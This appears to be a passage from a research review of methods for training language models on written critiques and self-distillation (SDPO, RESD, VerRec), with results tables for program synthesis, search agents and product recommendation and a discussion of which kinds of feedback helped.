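| Task | Untrained | SDPO | SDPO, also trained on its own successes | RESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tape programs | 0.4% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 35.8% |
| Bouncing balls, easy | 0.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 4.3% |
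| Bouncing balls, medium | 1.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 7.3% |
| Financial labels | 39.3% | 40.9% | 50.3% | 53.7% |

The gain is large on the tape programs but small in absolute terms on the simulations. On financial labels, most of the gain comes from letting SDPO learn from its own successes, and reflection adds only about three points.

On the tape task, too, other parts of the method helped besides reflections. The full method passed 77% of individual test cases. It passed 51% without reflections and about 60% without either the playbook or the saved solutions. SDPO passed 38%. The saved solutions mattered because training made up to four updates on each batch of problems, so a program that worked at one update could guide the next.

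RESD also improved faster than GRPO at first, using one attempt per question while GRPO used eight. This comparison doesn't count the text the model writes for its reflections and playbook. RESD later became unstable on the easy simulation task, and Zhang and colleagues suggest switching to GRPO once successes are common enough for GRPO to work.

### When the student can't use what the teacher knows

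*Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?* (Yang, Meng and Wen, July 2026) used successful attempts as feedback instead of critiques. Qwen2.5-3B learned to answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia. It made five attempts at each question, and if one succeeded, the teacher read it while rescoring the others.

The teacher often answered better than the student when both were tested, but the student didn't catch up, and its success rate stayed near zero for most of training. The student drifted into stock patterns of reasoning and searching that looked varied but had little to do with the question. These failures led to more failures, because the teacher had nothing to read when no attempt in a group succeeded.

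Yang and colleagues suggest that a teacher with a successful attempt in its prompt behaves as if it has already found the evidence, whereas the student still has to find it. Their example, a question about whether Henri Leconte or Jonathan Stark won more Grand Slam tennis titles, shows a related problem. The "successful" attempt consists of one search, which retrieves three passages that are all about Stark, and the answer "Jonathan Stark". The answer counted as correct, but the search didn't establish it, so a student that copies this attempt learns to stop searching too early.

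Training was much more stable when the teacher changed more slowly than the student, as Hübotter and colleagues had found for coding. Average accuracy over seven test sets then rose from 11.4% to 20.6%. On the five sets from collections the model hadn't trained on, it rose from 11.3% to 19.8%. The student could therefore learn some of the teacher's advantage. GRPO still did far better, averaging 34.8% over the seven sets, and adding self-distillation to GRPO made it worse.

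Replacing the self-teacher with a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, made early progress steadier and gave a final average of 27.4%. Showing this teacher a successful attempt lowered the student's success rate during training. Evidently, putting more information in a teacher's prompt can make the teacher a worse guide for a student that won't have that information.

### Written reviews in recommendation

*More Than a Score* combines written feedback with a scalar reward for recommending products. A model based on Qwen2.5-3B reads a customer's Amazon purchase history and suggests the next item. A larger model plays the customer and writes a rating and a short review. In one example, the model recommends *Twilight* to a reader of *The Hobbit* and *Harry Potter*. The simulated reader asks for less romance and more adventure, and the model suggests *The Lightning Thief* instead.

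VerRec puts the original and revised suggestions in one GRPO group and rewards each according to whether it matches the item the customer chose next. As in RLTF, training makes good revisions more probable when the model can't see the review. VerRec differs from RLTF on revisions the model would rarely have written unaided, scoring each of their tokens by $p/(p+0.1)$, where $p$ is the token's probability without the review. This changes tokens with a probability of around 10% the most and has little effect on those the model was already almost certain to write.

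The baseline, MiniOneRec, starts from the same model and trains on scalar rewards alone. The measure is how often the customer's next item appears among the top ten suggestions, averaged over five runs.

| Products | Scalar reward only | With written reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Phones and accessories | 4.77% | 5.25% |
| Baby products | 2.47% | 2.79% |
| Books | 5.87% | 6.23% |

The relative gains were 6% to 13%, measured on purchases made later than those in training. On books, the two methods tied when only the top five suggestions counted. Training with reviews took 1.47 times as long in total, but in the phones test the scalar-only method needed about 1.9 times as many steps to reach the same training reward.

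The researchers also tried replacing the reviews with "I like it" or "I do not like it", which gave about the same results as no feedback. Giving the model a different customer's review of the same product was worse than giving it none, evidently because the review described somebody else's taste. A simulator wrote the reviews, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with real customers who say less or write less clearly.

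### What the useful critiques have in common

The weakest feedback in these studies mostly repeated the reward. "Incorrect" and "I do not like it" add almost nothing to a score of 0, and an error message with no explanation helped little more when the model couldn't work out the cause. The critiques that helped identified a specific part of the attempt and indicated what should replace it.

Reference solutions and successful searches supplied a correct answer, but that wasn't enough either. They described a different attempt from the student's, so the teacher's scores mixed correction with irrelevant differences. Kara and Ersoy's critiques did better because they left the correct part of the student's work alone. The other customer's review was about the right product, but it failed for much the same reason as the reference solutions, since it was about the wrong person.

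It is harder to tell how much of the benefit came from the form of the critiques and how much from the critic knowing more than the learner. In three of the studies, the feedback came from a model with roughly 10 to 30 times as many parameters as the learner. RESD is the exception, since the learner wrote its own reflections and the new facts came from running its programs. None of the experiments had the same critic locate errors without correcting them. Locating the error accounted for most of the saving in the five-step code, so it would be useful to know how much of that benefit remains with a language model.

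All five studies tested their models on new problems or later purchases, which avoids the main flaw in SDPO's original coding test. But most of the tests stay close to the training task, and the replication of SDPO found the worst losses in subjects the model hadn't trained on. Two of the studies also checked abilities outside the training task. Zhang and colleagues tested whether RESD preserved the model's ability to follow instructions. Song and colleagues' model trained on stories improved from 5.7 to 6.7 out of 10 on WritingBench, which covers much more than fiction.
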